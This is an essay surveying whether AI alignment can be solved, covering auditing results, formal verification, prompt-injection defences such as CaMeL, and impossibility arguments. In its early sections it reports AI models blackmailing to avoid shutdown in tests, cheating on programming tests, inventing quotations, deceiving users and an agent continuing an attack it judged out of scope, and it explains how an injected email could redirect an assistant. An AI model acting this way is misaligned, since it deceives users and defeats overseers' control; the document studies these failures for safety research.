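By early 2026 some researchers believed alignment was most of the way to being solved. A year earlier, Leike had been worried because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One new model often cheated on programming tests, another often lied, and most of the models he had in mind would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being permanently shut down. He described his concerns in a memo to colleagues, which he later said had not aged well.

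Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. One AI model uses a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to make the model under test misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved at around the same time. For one kind of failure, in which a model acting as an agent acts against the people it works for, Anthropic made additional training material, and the rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

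These results support claims about particular models and about a method for making models like them. Leike called the measure very imperfect. He regarded the alignment of models far more capable than people as unsolved, because much of the method depends on researchers reading and understanding what their models produce, which they could still do. He also distinguished having a method from using it, writing that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". Knowing how to align models doesn't help if the models people run are not aligned.

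Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues mainly that when models misbehave, they have usually misjudged what people want. In one well-known test, a model acting as a stock trader bought shares on inside information after its colleagues had told it how much depended on the decision. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model took this as a hint to use the information, as a junior trader might. He also cites a finding that the rate of a misbehaviour fell to nearly 0 per cent when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that present tools will probably be enough.

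Some of his readers were not persuaded. One posted a conversation in which a model had invented quotations from a document and, when asked for real ones, invented more. Another pointed to Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time even though it had been told to say if a task was impossible. A later case is even harder to square with his explanation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. One of the AI agents wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then gave as reasons to continue that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing it. That agent had not misjudged what people wanted. A single incident is little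 evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that the most efficient way for a model to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts, including what it is to be good, and that this makes good behaviour much easier to obtain. Alfour replies that neither people nor models have discovered a general concept of good, and that human moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations.

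Dalrymple conceded that models still often try to deceive their users, so he was not claiming that they reliably act on what they have learned. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on a podcast interview, he expects both rogue and aligned AI systems, and hopes that the aligned ones will form a defensive coalition. So his forecast could be right even if many models are misaligned.

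Much of the disagreement concerned future models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly judges that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The public heard a much simpler version of the debate in September 2026, when a resigning Anthropic researcher accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

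None of these people claimed that no more work was needed. Even Garriga-Alonso wrote that developers should keep doing the obvious things and watch for warning signs. The category-error objection applies mainly to the idea that the work can end, and it is hard to find a researcher who defends it.

### Solving it without solving it for ever

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a careful definition of a solution, starting from two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on Earth. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI with vastly better cognitive abilities than any human expert. On his definition, people have solved the alignment problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent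 agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from two other ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but can use them safely only for limited work, such as mathematics. Either might be the wiser choice, and he wants both to remain options.

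Carlsmith's definition requires less than people might expect of a solution. AI doesn't have to share human values completely or stay safe permanently, or even for the next few decades, and the same techniques don't have to work for still more powerful systems. One company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while another company's rogue system was already loose. He admits it sounds strange to say people solved a problem and later failed on it, but he thinks demanding permanence is an attempt to control the future too tightly.

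Carlsmith defines a solution largely as an ability that people acquire (they "become able"), much as Leike treats it as a method. An ability can exist at one time and be lost or outgrown later, so claiming to have it need not mean claiming anything about the rest of history. The definition also requires that no loss of control has happened so far. A developer could confirm that by checking what has happened, but would learn nothing from it about whether control will be lost next year.

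### The case that alignment cannot be solved

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not make society safe.

The argument about definition starts with the question of what a system should be aligned to. Developers have to decide whose wishes count, find out what those people want, and keep up as their wishes change. AI itself may change those wishes, as when people who use AI agents every day come to accept the agents making more decisions. Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results. Suppose that in 2000 an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had done just what its users wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, anyone who looked only at consequences would have to call that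 system misaligned. Großmann concludes that people should set the target in advance and judge the system against it.

This is good advice, and it also shows why a missing target is not a category error. "This model is aligned" is incomplete without a target, just as "This plank is longer" is incomplete until the speaker adds what it is longer than. Choosing the target fairly may be very hard, but the claim means something once someone has chosen.

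Großmann's conclusion that alignment is unsolvable is about general guarantees. There are mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about a complex model, and monitoring and training each have known gaps. Scale makes this worse, because a model that fails once in ten million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day. Großmann accepts, however, that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. This is compatible with many claims of the form "this model has this property here".

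Großmann's last argument is that a system can go wrong even when each of its parts is good. In one cited study, researchers used models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude, and compared single models with organisations of several models. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that no such study established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so these studies do not quite show that aligned agents form misaligned groups. Another example involves no misaligned agents. If AI makes official complaints almost effortless to write, thousands of people can each send one for good reasons and overwhelm an office that was set up to read a few dozen.

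Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from an analogy with nuclear technology. They argue that reactors and warheads mostly do what their operators intend, yet the world remains in danger of nuclear war. They would put more effort into government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters, because these will still matter when careless or malicious people have powerful AI. Their opponents reply that secure laboratories for dangerous viruses were worth inventing even though some scientists work without them. Both sides think that good technical methods and good institutions are necessary, but they disagree about which is in shorter supply.

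Neither argument needs the claim that calling alignment solved is a category error, and both fit badly with it. Anyone who argues that solving alignment would not be enough has to suppose that somebody might solve it. The nuclear comparison even depends on treating a technical problem as solved.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann takes this to mean solved once and for all, but the wording leaves open how much alignment work would follow. Similarly, a regulator may ground an airliner until engineers have solved a problem with its rudder, and still expect mechanics to inspect the rudder afterwards.

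### Testing the five claims

The claim that no AI disaster will happen is a prediction, like a weather forecast, so it is not a category error, though it may be false and nobody can yet know that it is true. Whether it comes true also depends on what people do. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Treating the absence of disasters as a feature of a model's weights would be a category error in Ryle's sense, because whether disasters happen depends on everyone who builds, runs or attacks AI systems.

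It makes more sense to claim that a model has a stated property. A model can be aligned even when nobody is running it, just as a sugar lump is soluble while it sits in the bowl. Calling sugar soluble describes what it would do in water, and calling a model honest can describe what it would do when asked certain questions. Such a claim must include its conditions, because sugar that dissolves in tea will not dissolve in oil. If the model would lie under the stated conditions, the claim is false.

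Ryle also distinguished capacities, which are abilities to get something right, from tendencies, which are inclinations to act in some way. He observed that we call someone who fakes a skill a charlatan and someone who fakes a motive a hypocrite. An examination is fairly good at exposing charlatans, because a person who can't do algebra can't pretend to for long, but it is much worse at exposing hypocrites, who can behave well while the examiner is watching. Alignment is mainly a matter of tendency, so a developer who shows that a model is able to follow its instructions has not yet shown that it is inclined to follow them.

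The claim to have a method is about what developers are able to do. They can have this ability, lack it, or, as Leike holds, have it only for some models. Someone who extends his results to superhuman systems is making a premature claim, which further research could support or refute. If a random change in training happened to produce one honest model, the developers would still lack a method, like the owner of the clock that a jolt repaired.

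An institution's ability to detect and correct failures is also a capacity, similar to the four abilities that Hollnagel asks of an organisation. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on it. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he says the problem has turned out less hard than people feared because developers can get alignment wrong repeatedly, survive, and learn from their mistakes. Whether they can depends on how quickly people notice failures and how much damage each one does before they fix it. Investigators can test his claim with exercises and past incidents, and they would need to test it again when the staff or the technology changed.

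The remaining claim is that no more work is needed. This is true for some hazards, as in the house with no gas supply. For deployed AI systems it is almost certainly false, because people keep changing the models, the tools and the uses, but it is still meaningful. The category error is in an inference that people may use to reach it, that because we have shown we can keep these systems aligned, we no longer have to keep them aligned. This treats a lasting achievement as a momentary one. Ryle identifies category errors by the absurdities they lead to, and this inference leads to one, since by the same reasoning a man who had proved he could keep a secret would no longer have to keep it.

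### A tank that always needs draining

There is a good reply to the critics that doesn't dispute any of their facts. Engineers can establish a capacity once, even if the system has to use it continually. A water tank is an example.

Water flows into the tank at a rate that varies unpredictably but never exceeds *D* litres a second. An operator controls a drain that can remove up to *U* litres a second. If the operator always knows the inflow exactly and can adjust the drain instantly, they can hold the level steady for every possible inflow by letting out exactly as much as comes in, as long as *U* is at least *D*.

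The operator does not need to measure the inflow to prevent an overflow. Suppose the tank holds *x* litres now and has a capacity of *H*. If the operator opens the drain fully, then one second later the tank will hold at most *x* + *D* − *U* litres, or nothing if it runs dry. When *U* is at least *D*, that is no more than *x*, so a tank that is within its limit now will still be within it a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every later second. If *U* is less than *D*, the tank gains *D* − *U* litres every second at maximum inflow even with the drain fully open, so it will overflow if that inflow lasts long enough.

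If a tank has an inflow of up to 10 litres a second and a drain that can remove 12, the proof that it won't overflow takes a few lines, and nobody has to repeat it. The draining never ends, though, and at full inflow it comes to 864,000 litres a day. If a builder then connects another pipe and the inflow can reach 15 litres a second, the tank can gain 3 litres a second. With room for another 1,200 litres, it can overflow in 400 seconds. The tank and drain haven't changed and the proof had no mistake in it, but it covered only inflows of up to 10 litres a second.

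The proof established what control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, calls invariance. A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts inside the set always stays inside it. The definition extends to systems that an operator steers against disturbances. The function *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) gives the state that follows from state *x* when the operator takes action *u* and the disturbance is *w*. A set *S* is robustly control invariant if, for every *x* in *S*, some permitted *u* keeps *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) in *S* for every permitted *w*. In the tank, *S* is every volume from zero to *H*, and opening the drain fully is an action that always works. An engineer needs to check only one step, because induction extends the result to all later steps. For systems that change smoothly, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, under mild conditions, it is enough to check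 that the system never moves outwards at the boundary of the set.

This kind of invariance is a settled property, meaning that someone has shown it holds for a fixed object under stated assumptions, and it needs no new proof as long as neither changes. It is also a property of something that never stops operating. The critics are right that the activity has no end, but that does not mean nothing about it can be finished.

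*Non-termination* anticipates part of this reply. It objects that if "solving" alignment just means committing to maintain it forever, then the problem never reaches a solved state, and calling it solved invites complacency. But an operator with an 8-litre drain and an operator with a 12-litre drain both face endless work, and only the second can be sure of keeping the floor dry. An engineer who replaces the smaller drain with the larger has solved something. The worry about complacency, which Weick shared, is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it does not make the claim that alignment is solved a logical mistake.

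The proof also shows how a person could become complacent. It establishes that the level *can* be held, because a suitable action is always available, but somebody still has to take that action. If an operator reads the proof and goes home, the building may flood even though the proof is correct.

### What is the inflow?

Alignment differs from the tank in several ways, each of which weakens a guarantee. Real operators don't have perfect gauges or instant drains. Delay alone is manageable if the operator leaves enough room. If it takes 30 seconds to notice a rise and open the drain, up to 300 litres can come in at the original maximum of 10 litres a second, so the operator must act while there is room for at least 300 more. A faulty gauge is worse, because no margin is large enough if the operator never learns that the level is rising. Leike's concern about superhuman models is like the faulty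 gauge. He writes that if researchers can't understand what a model is doing, improving it would be like raising the score on a test they can neither inspect nor fully trust.

The tank also has only one kind of disturbance and needs only one kind of response. Ashby's law of requisite variety applies where disturbances call for different responses. A large drain isn't enough then, because a branch can block the pipe whatever the drain's size. The drain may also silt up over the years, so that *U* falls while people keep quoting the old figure. Similarly, an institution that could correct AI failures two years ago may no longer be able to, because it has lost the people who knew how.

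The biggest difference is in *D*, the limit the proof needs on what can come in. For the tank, the size of the pipes sets that limit. People who attack AI systems look for whatever the designers left out, so some disturbances are chosen to exceed the limit. If Großmann is right that AI changes what people want from it, the disturbances also depend on what the system has already done. The tank's owner can also safely discover that the estimate of *D* was too low, because an overflow only leaves a wet floor. It is harder to say whether upkeep can work when a single failure is fatal, or when AI systems do the upkeep.

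A developer who says that alignment is solved should therefore be able to specify *D*, meaning the uses, attackers and changes that the claim allows for. Engineers can sometimes do this completely for a model with fixed weights and a precisely limited set of inputs, but nobody can yet do so for a chatbot open to the public.

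## Which properties of a model can be settled for good?

To settle a property, as in the water tank example, we need a fixed object, an exact claim and assumptions that other people can check. Some proofs about software meet all three conditions, and the best known are about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a fault in it can crash every program running on it.

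### What people have proved about seL4

In 2009 the seL4 kernel's developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Later proofs extended the result to the machine code for some processors and showed that one program on the kernel cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or read its information without authorisation. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

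seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code have to be correct, and so do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware has to work as the developers' model of it predicts. Devices that write directly to memory have to be absent or well behaved, because such a device could overwrite the kernel itself. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the routes included in the hardware model, and the developers know that some are missing. For example, a program that times how long another one takes may learn something about its data.

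This list makes the guarantee usable, because a customer deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few stated assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The project still tests the verified code, because the proof cannot show whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

### Proving it again after a change

Each proof covers particular code on a particular type of processor. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the most complete set of proofs is for 32-bit Arm v7 processors. For x86 processors, the kind in many desktop computers, the proofs cover the C code but not the machine code. Moving the kernel from Arm v7 to x86 therefore loses part of the guarantee.

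According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proofs have to evolve as the kernel gains features and runs on new hardware. The work required depends less on the size of a change than on how much else it affects. The developers reported in 2009 that a new system call, which only bundled existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another feature added less than 5 per cent to the code but affected the whole kernel, and the proof took about a year of one person's work.

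Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI is now making them much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. No person will read them, but a proof checker can check them.

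If developers can redo a proof after every change, it matters less whether the first one lasts. They still have to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the program, and they think that writing these has become the bottleneck. They write for a company that specialises in verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the continued testing of seL4 supports it.

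### Is it still the same model?

An AI model meets the first condition unusually well, because its weights are a file and anyone with two copies can check that they match exactly. People who use a model over the internet cannot do this, and a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. With that much overhead, a provider might prove a few important replies but hardly all of them.

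Such a proof establishes which model replied, but the reply may still be false or harmful. To rule that out, developers need an exact claim about behaviour. The claim may concern a model-level property, which the model has whoever runs it and wherever, or a system-level property, which arises from how the model, its surroundings and people interact. The main candidates, in order of how firmly they can be settled, are bounds on a network's outputs, limits built around the model, knowledge left out of its training, and general honesty or good values.

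### Bounds on a network's outputs

A neural network is a long calculation, so people can prove things about it. The usual claim is that every input in one range will produce an output in another. Many networks are made of simple units called ReLUs. Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

A quick way to prove such a claim is to follow ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. Two units each pass on *x*, and the output is the first unit minus the second, plus 1, so it is always exactly 1. But the quick method uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the output lies between 0 and 2. If the requirement is an output of at least 0.5, the method cannot confirm that the network meets it, even though it does.

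Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. Within each half, the two units differ by at most 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5. But the number of cases to check doubles with each added input. Halving every range produces about a million cases for a network with 20 inputs, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tried the quick method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified at most 49 per cent of the region. This is a limit of the method, because this network would be easy to check exactly. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so someone could check every piece. Agarwal's 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of points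 doesn't establish whether the network met the requirement everywhere, but an exact check would.

With more inputs and layers, the number of pieces can grow too fast for this. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied an exact tool, Reluplex, to 300-unit networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Faster tools have since checked image classifiers with millions of weights, and in a few competition problems more than a hundred million, but only for very small changes to a given picture.

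The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion of them, and a useful claim about such a model would have to cover a huge variety of texts. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with limited inputs, but treats how much can be verified about today's language models as an open question. The claims that can be proved are also modest. For example, a proof that small changes to a picture will not alter a classifier's answer does not show that the answer was right.

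### Limits built around the model

Engineers can avoid the problem of size by proving a property of the software around the model instead. Let *f* be the model and *x* its input. Let *g* be a program that receives the model's requests and carries out only those in a permitted set *A*. To prove that *g*(*f*(*x*)) is always in *A*, they only have to show that *g*(*y*) is in *A* for every possible request *y*. This proof doesn't depend on *f*, so it holds however large or badly behaved the model is.

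For example, an assistant with no access to a payment system cannot make a payment, as long as the software that enforces its permissions works. This is a system-level property, and it lasts only until somebody changes the permissions. The assistant may still persuade a person to make a payment.

Many assistants sometimes need a dangerous permission. An assistant that can read and send email may read a message telling it to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, and may obey as if the user had asked. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces a defence called CaMeL.

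Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it. A second model extracts the two items from the notes but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each item came from and who may see it, and checks each action against a security policy.

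Text hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the first model never reads them. It could still supply a false address, but the software will block the email if the policy allows the document to go only to people who already have access to it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for such assistants, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent.

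That is a small sacrifice for a real guarantee, but the guarantee covers actions, not beliefs. A hidden instruction can still make the second model produce a misleading summary, which the user may read and act on. The guarantee also depends on policies that somebody has to write, and Großmann cites an argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that fixed policies either admit attacks that manipulate the context or block legitimate requests. If a company's assistant may pay only suppliers on an approved list, it will turn away a genuine new supplier and pay a fraudster who has got onto the list.

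Two guarantees can also fail when combined. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, proves this for an agent that is unsure about both a number and a category. Suppose an agent may pay up to £100 to an established supplier but only £80 to a new one. It reads an invoice as £75 from an established supplier, though the amount could be wrong by £10 and the supplier might be new. If only the amount is wrong, the agent pays at most £85, within the £100 limit. If only the category is wrong, it pays £75, within the £80 limit. But if both are wrong, it may pay £85 to a new supplier, which exceeds the £80 limit. An engineer who checked the two uncertainties separately would approve the payment.

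Limits of this kind depend on policies, tools and accounts, which change more often than a model's weights, so they rank below bounds on a fixed network. But they are more useful today because they work with the most capable models.

### Knowledge left out of training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the limits placed around it, or retrain it. Großmann cites a finding that removing such a model's safety training is easier than increasing its underlying biological capabilities. This suggests that a model that never learned something dangerous may be safer than one that learned it and was then taught to refuse.

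Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. For some of the models, they first filtered the training data to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of key terms to find suspicious documents and a classifier to check those more carefully. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

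Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on texts about biological threats. The filtered models were resistant to up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). By the researchers' measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

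The models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it. A deployed system can therefore have access to knowledge that its model lacks. Großmann also cites work showing that someone can combine individually harmless answers to reveal harmful information.

Once a model has been trained without certain documents, that fact about its training is permanent. Researchers infer from tests that the model lacks the knowledge, and an attacker with more than 300 million tokens of text might do better than they did. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the general science left in its training data. Filtering therefore provides good evidence of a lasting difference, but not proof.

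### Honesty, good values and the inside of a model

The claim "this model is honest" is closer to what most people want settled. Proving it would require stating honesty as a condition that every output must meet, such as containing only true statements. To check that, someone would need to know the truth about everything the model might be asked. The condition would also count a model as dishonest for repeating a textbook's mistake.

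A better definition of honesty is that the model never asserts what it believes to be false. To prove that a model meets this definition, we would have to identify its beliefs among the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can yet do this precisely enough. Good values are even harder to define, because people disagree about what they are.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, might one day supply the missing definition. For years Anthropic's team tried to understand models fully by breaking networks into components that people could interpret and describing how those components interact. In December 2026 the team announced that it had shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms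 has proved difficult. There has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Much of the reason for the change is urgency, so the change does not show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needed to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved.

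A second team, at Google DeepMind, had already made a similar choice. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Since two leading teams have turned to nearer-term goals, a developer should not count on having a full explanation of a model soon, so it should not plan on a proof of honesty that requires one.

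### Why there is no perfect checker

Suppose somebody did manage to state honesty exactly. Agarwal asks whether a general procedure could then check any model for it, and defines three things people would want from such a procedure:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned model.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned model.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, such as the square or the cube.

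Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs.

The first argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An assistant could run any program *Q* in the background, tell the truth as long as *Q* is running, and lie once *Q* stops. It would be honest forever if and only if *Q* never stops. A program that could decide whether any given assistant will always be honest could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or no program has.

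Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the language models people use, because they have limited memory and numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations of those units, a number with 91 digits. Exact tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but this isn't guaranteed to work for every network. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also derives a conflict between the same three properties and extends it to finite systems.

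Agarwal's second argument is that test results may not show whether a model is aligned. For example, a model might take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If being aligned means outputting 1 for at least 95 per cent of inputs, the threshold must be at most 0.05. A model with a threshold of 0.04 is then aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get identical answers from both, so any verdict based on those answers will either certify the misaligned model, which is unsound, or reject the aligned one, which is incomplete.

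More generally, *n* questions always leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide, so more testing can shrink the gap but never close it. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned models falls in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject aligned models whose thresholds span at least half of it. That span is at least 0.05 of the whole range with nine questions and at least 0.0005 with 999.

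This example makes testing look weaker than it is, because a tester who knows that the standard is 0.05 can tell the two models apart by trying the input 0.05. But with a chatbot, nobody knows in advance which questions will be revealing, so the general lesson still holds.

More importantly, the argument applies only to a tester who learns solely from the model's answers. Someone who can open the file can read the threshold without asking the model anything. The quick and exact methods for small networks both work from the weights, which is how a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Agarwal's second theorem therefore limits what people can learn by testing, but not what they can prove from the weights. Agarwal claims that the theorem would hold even if NP-hard problems turned out to be easy, but that is true only for testers who cannot use the weights. For everyone else, the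 conflict between the three properties depends on the first theorem.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

Developers can have any two of speed, completeness and soundness. If they give up speed, exact tools can settle some questions about moderate-sized networks. If they give up completeness, they can prove claims about a model over a limited range of inputs, but some good models will go uncertified. If they give up soundness, they can test a model and estimate how likely they are to be wrong. Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in this last group. Where a mistake would be very harmful, it is usually better to give up completeness, because rejecting a good model does less harm than certifying a dangerous one.

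The impossibility results also concern procedures that must work for every model. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary programs as much as to AI, but developers still proved seL4 correct. They needed a proof about only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

A particular model may therefore have provable properties, especially narrow ones. But developers do not usually train language models to make proofs easy, and even if a model is honest, there may be no short proof that it is. Developers who want proofs will probably have to design systems to be provable, as seL4's developers did.

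### Guaranteed Safe AI and its model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guaranteeing an AI system's safety using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a serious accident in a year is below one in a million.

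Requiring the developer to supply a proof for the particular system they want to use is a good reply to the impossibility results, because it doesn't need a procedure that can judge every model. If nobody can find a proof, the system does not get used. This gives up completeness, since a system could have the required property and still go unused because nobody can prove it. It helps that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that AI is getting better at finding them.

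The weak point is the world model. Suppose the proof puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the world model omits something decisive. The overall risk could then be as high as about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. seL4's developers face the same problem with their model of the hardware, but a processor has published specifications, and they can test whether it behaves as expected. Guaranteed Safe AI is likely to work best in similar settings, such as a factory or a power grid, where engineers already have good models of the equipment.

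For a general assistant, people may not know what to include in the world model. Großmann gives the example of an AI system helping a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen that depends on a closely related form of binding appears, or was already spreading unnoticed, and the same help could now be dangerous. A proof based on the earlier world model would be correct but out of date, like the proof about the tank.

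## Why can a model that tested well behave badly when its use changes?

Developers cannot yet prove that a general assistant is honest or has good values, so they test it. A test shows how one set of weights behaved under the conditions the testers chose. People then train the model further, talk to it for hours, connect it to the internet or have it work with other models. The model may still behave well after these changes, but the test did not establish that it would.

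### Is safety a property of the model at all?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is mostly not a property of the model. Their AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lead people to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model drafting the email doesn't have access to. A marketing department and a criminal could send the model identical requests.

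A model has to treat identical requests alike. Suppose one in 10,000 of them comes from a criminal. If the model refuses them all, it turns away 9,999 honest users to stop the criminal, and if it helps them all, it helps the criminal too. Better training cannot solve this, because the request doesn't reveal the user's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For example, email scanners can check links in messages, and a company that reviews an account's last few hundred requests can learn more about the user's purpose than the model can from one request.

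They allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make them. They also expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures that involve no misuse. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of their points but rejects their title as too sweeping. It argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that choosing between them takes skill.

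McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional engineers assess downstream safety, such as how a self-driving car handles particular roads and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models is usually about upstream safety, such as whether a model can evade human control, whatever people use it for.

Upstream questions are about properties of the model itself. If a model tends to deceive people when a task is going badly, anyone who copies the weights copies that tendency, just as they copy any gap that filtered training data left in its knowledge. How much harm the tendency does depends on what the model has access to. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about harm from misuse, but their argument does not show that a model has no dispositions of its own. But a disposition depends on conditions, and testers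 may not know which ones matter.

### Further training can change more than its subject

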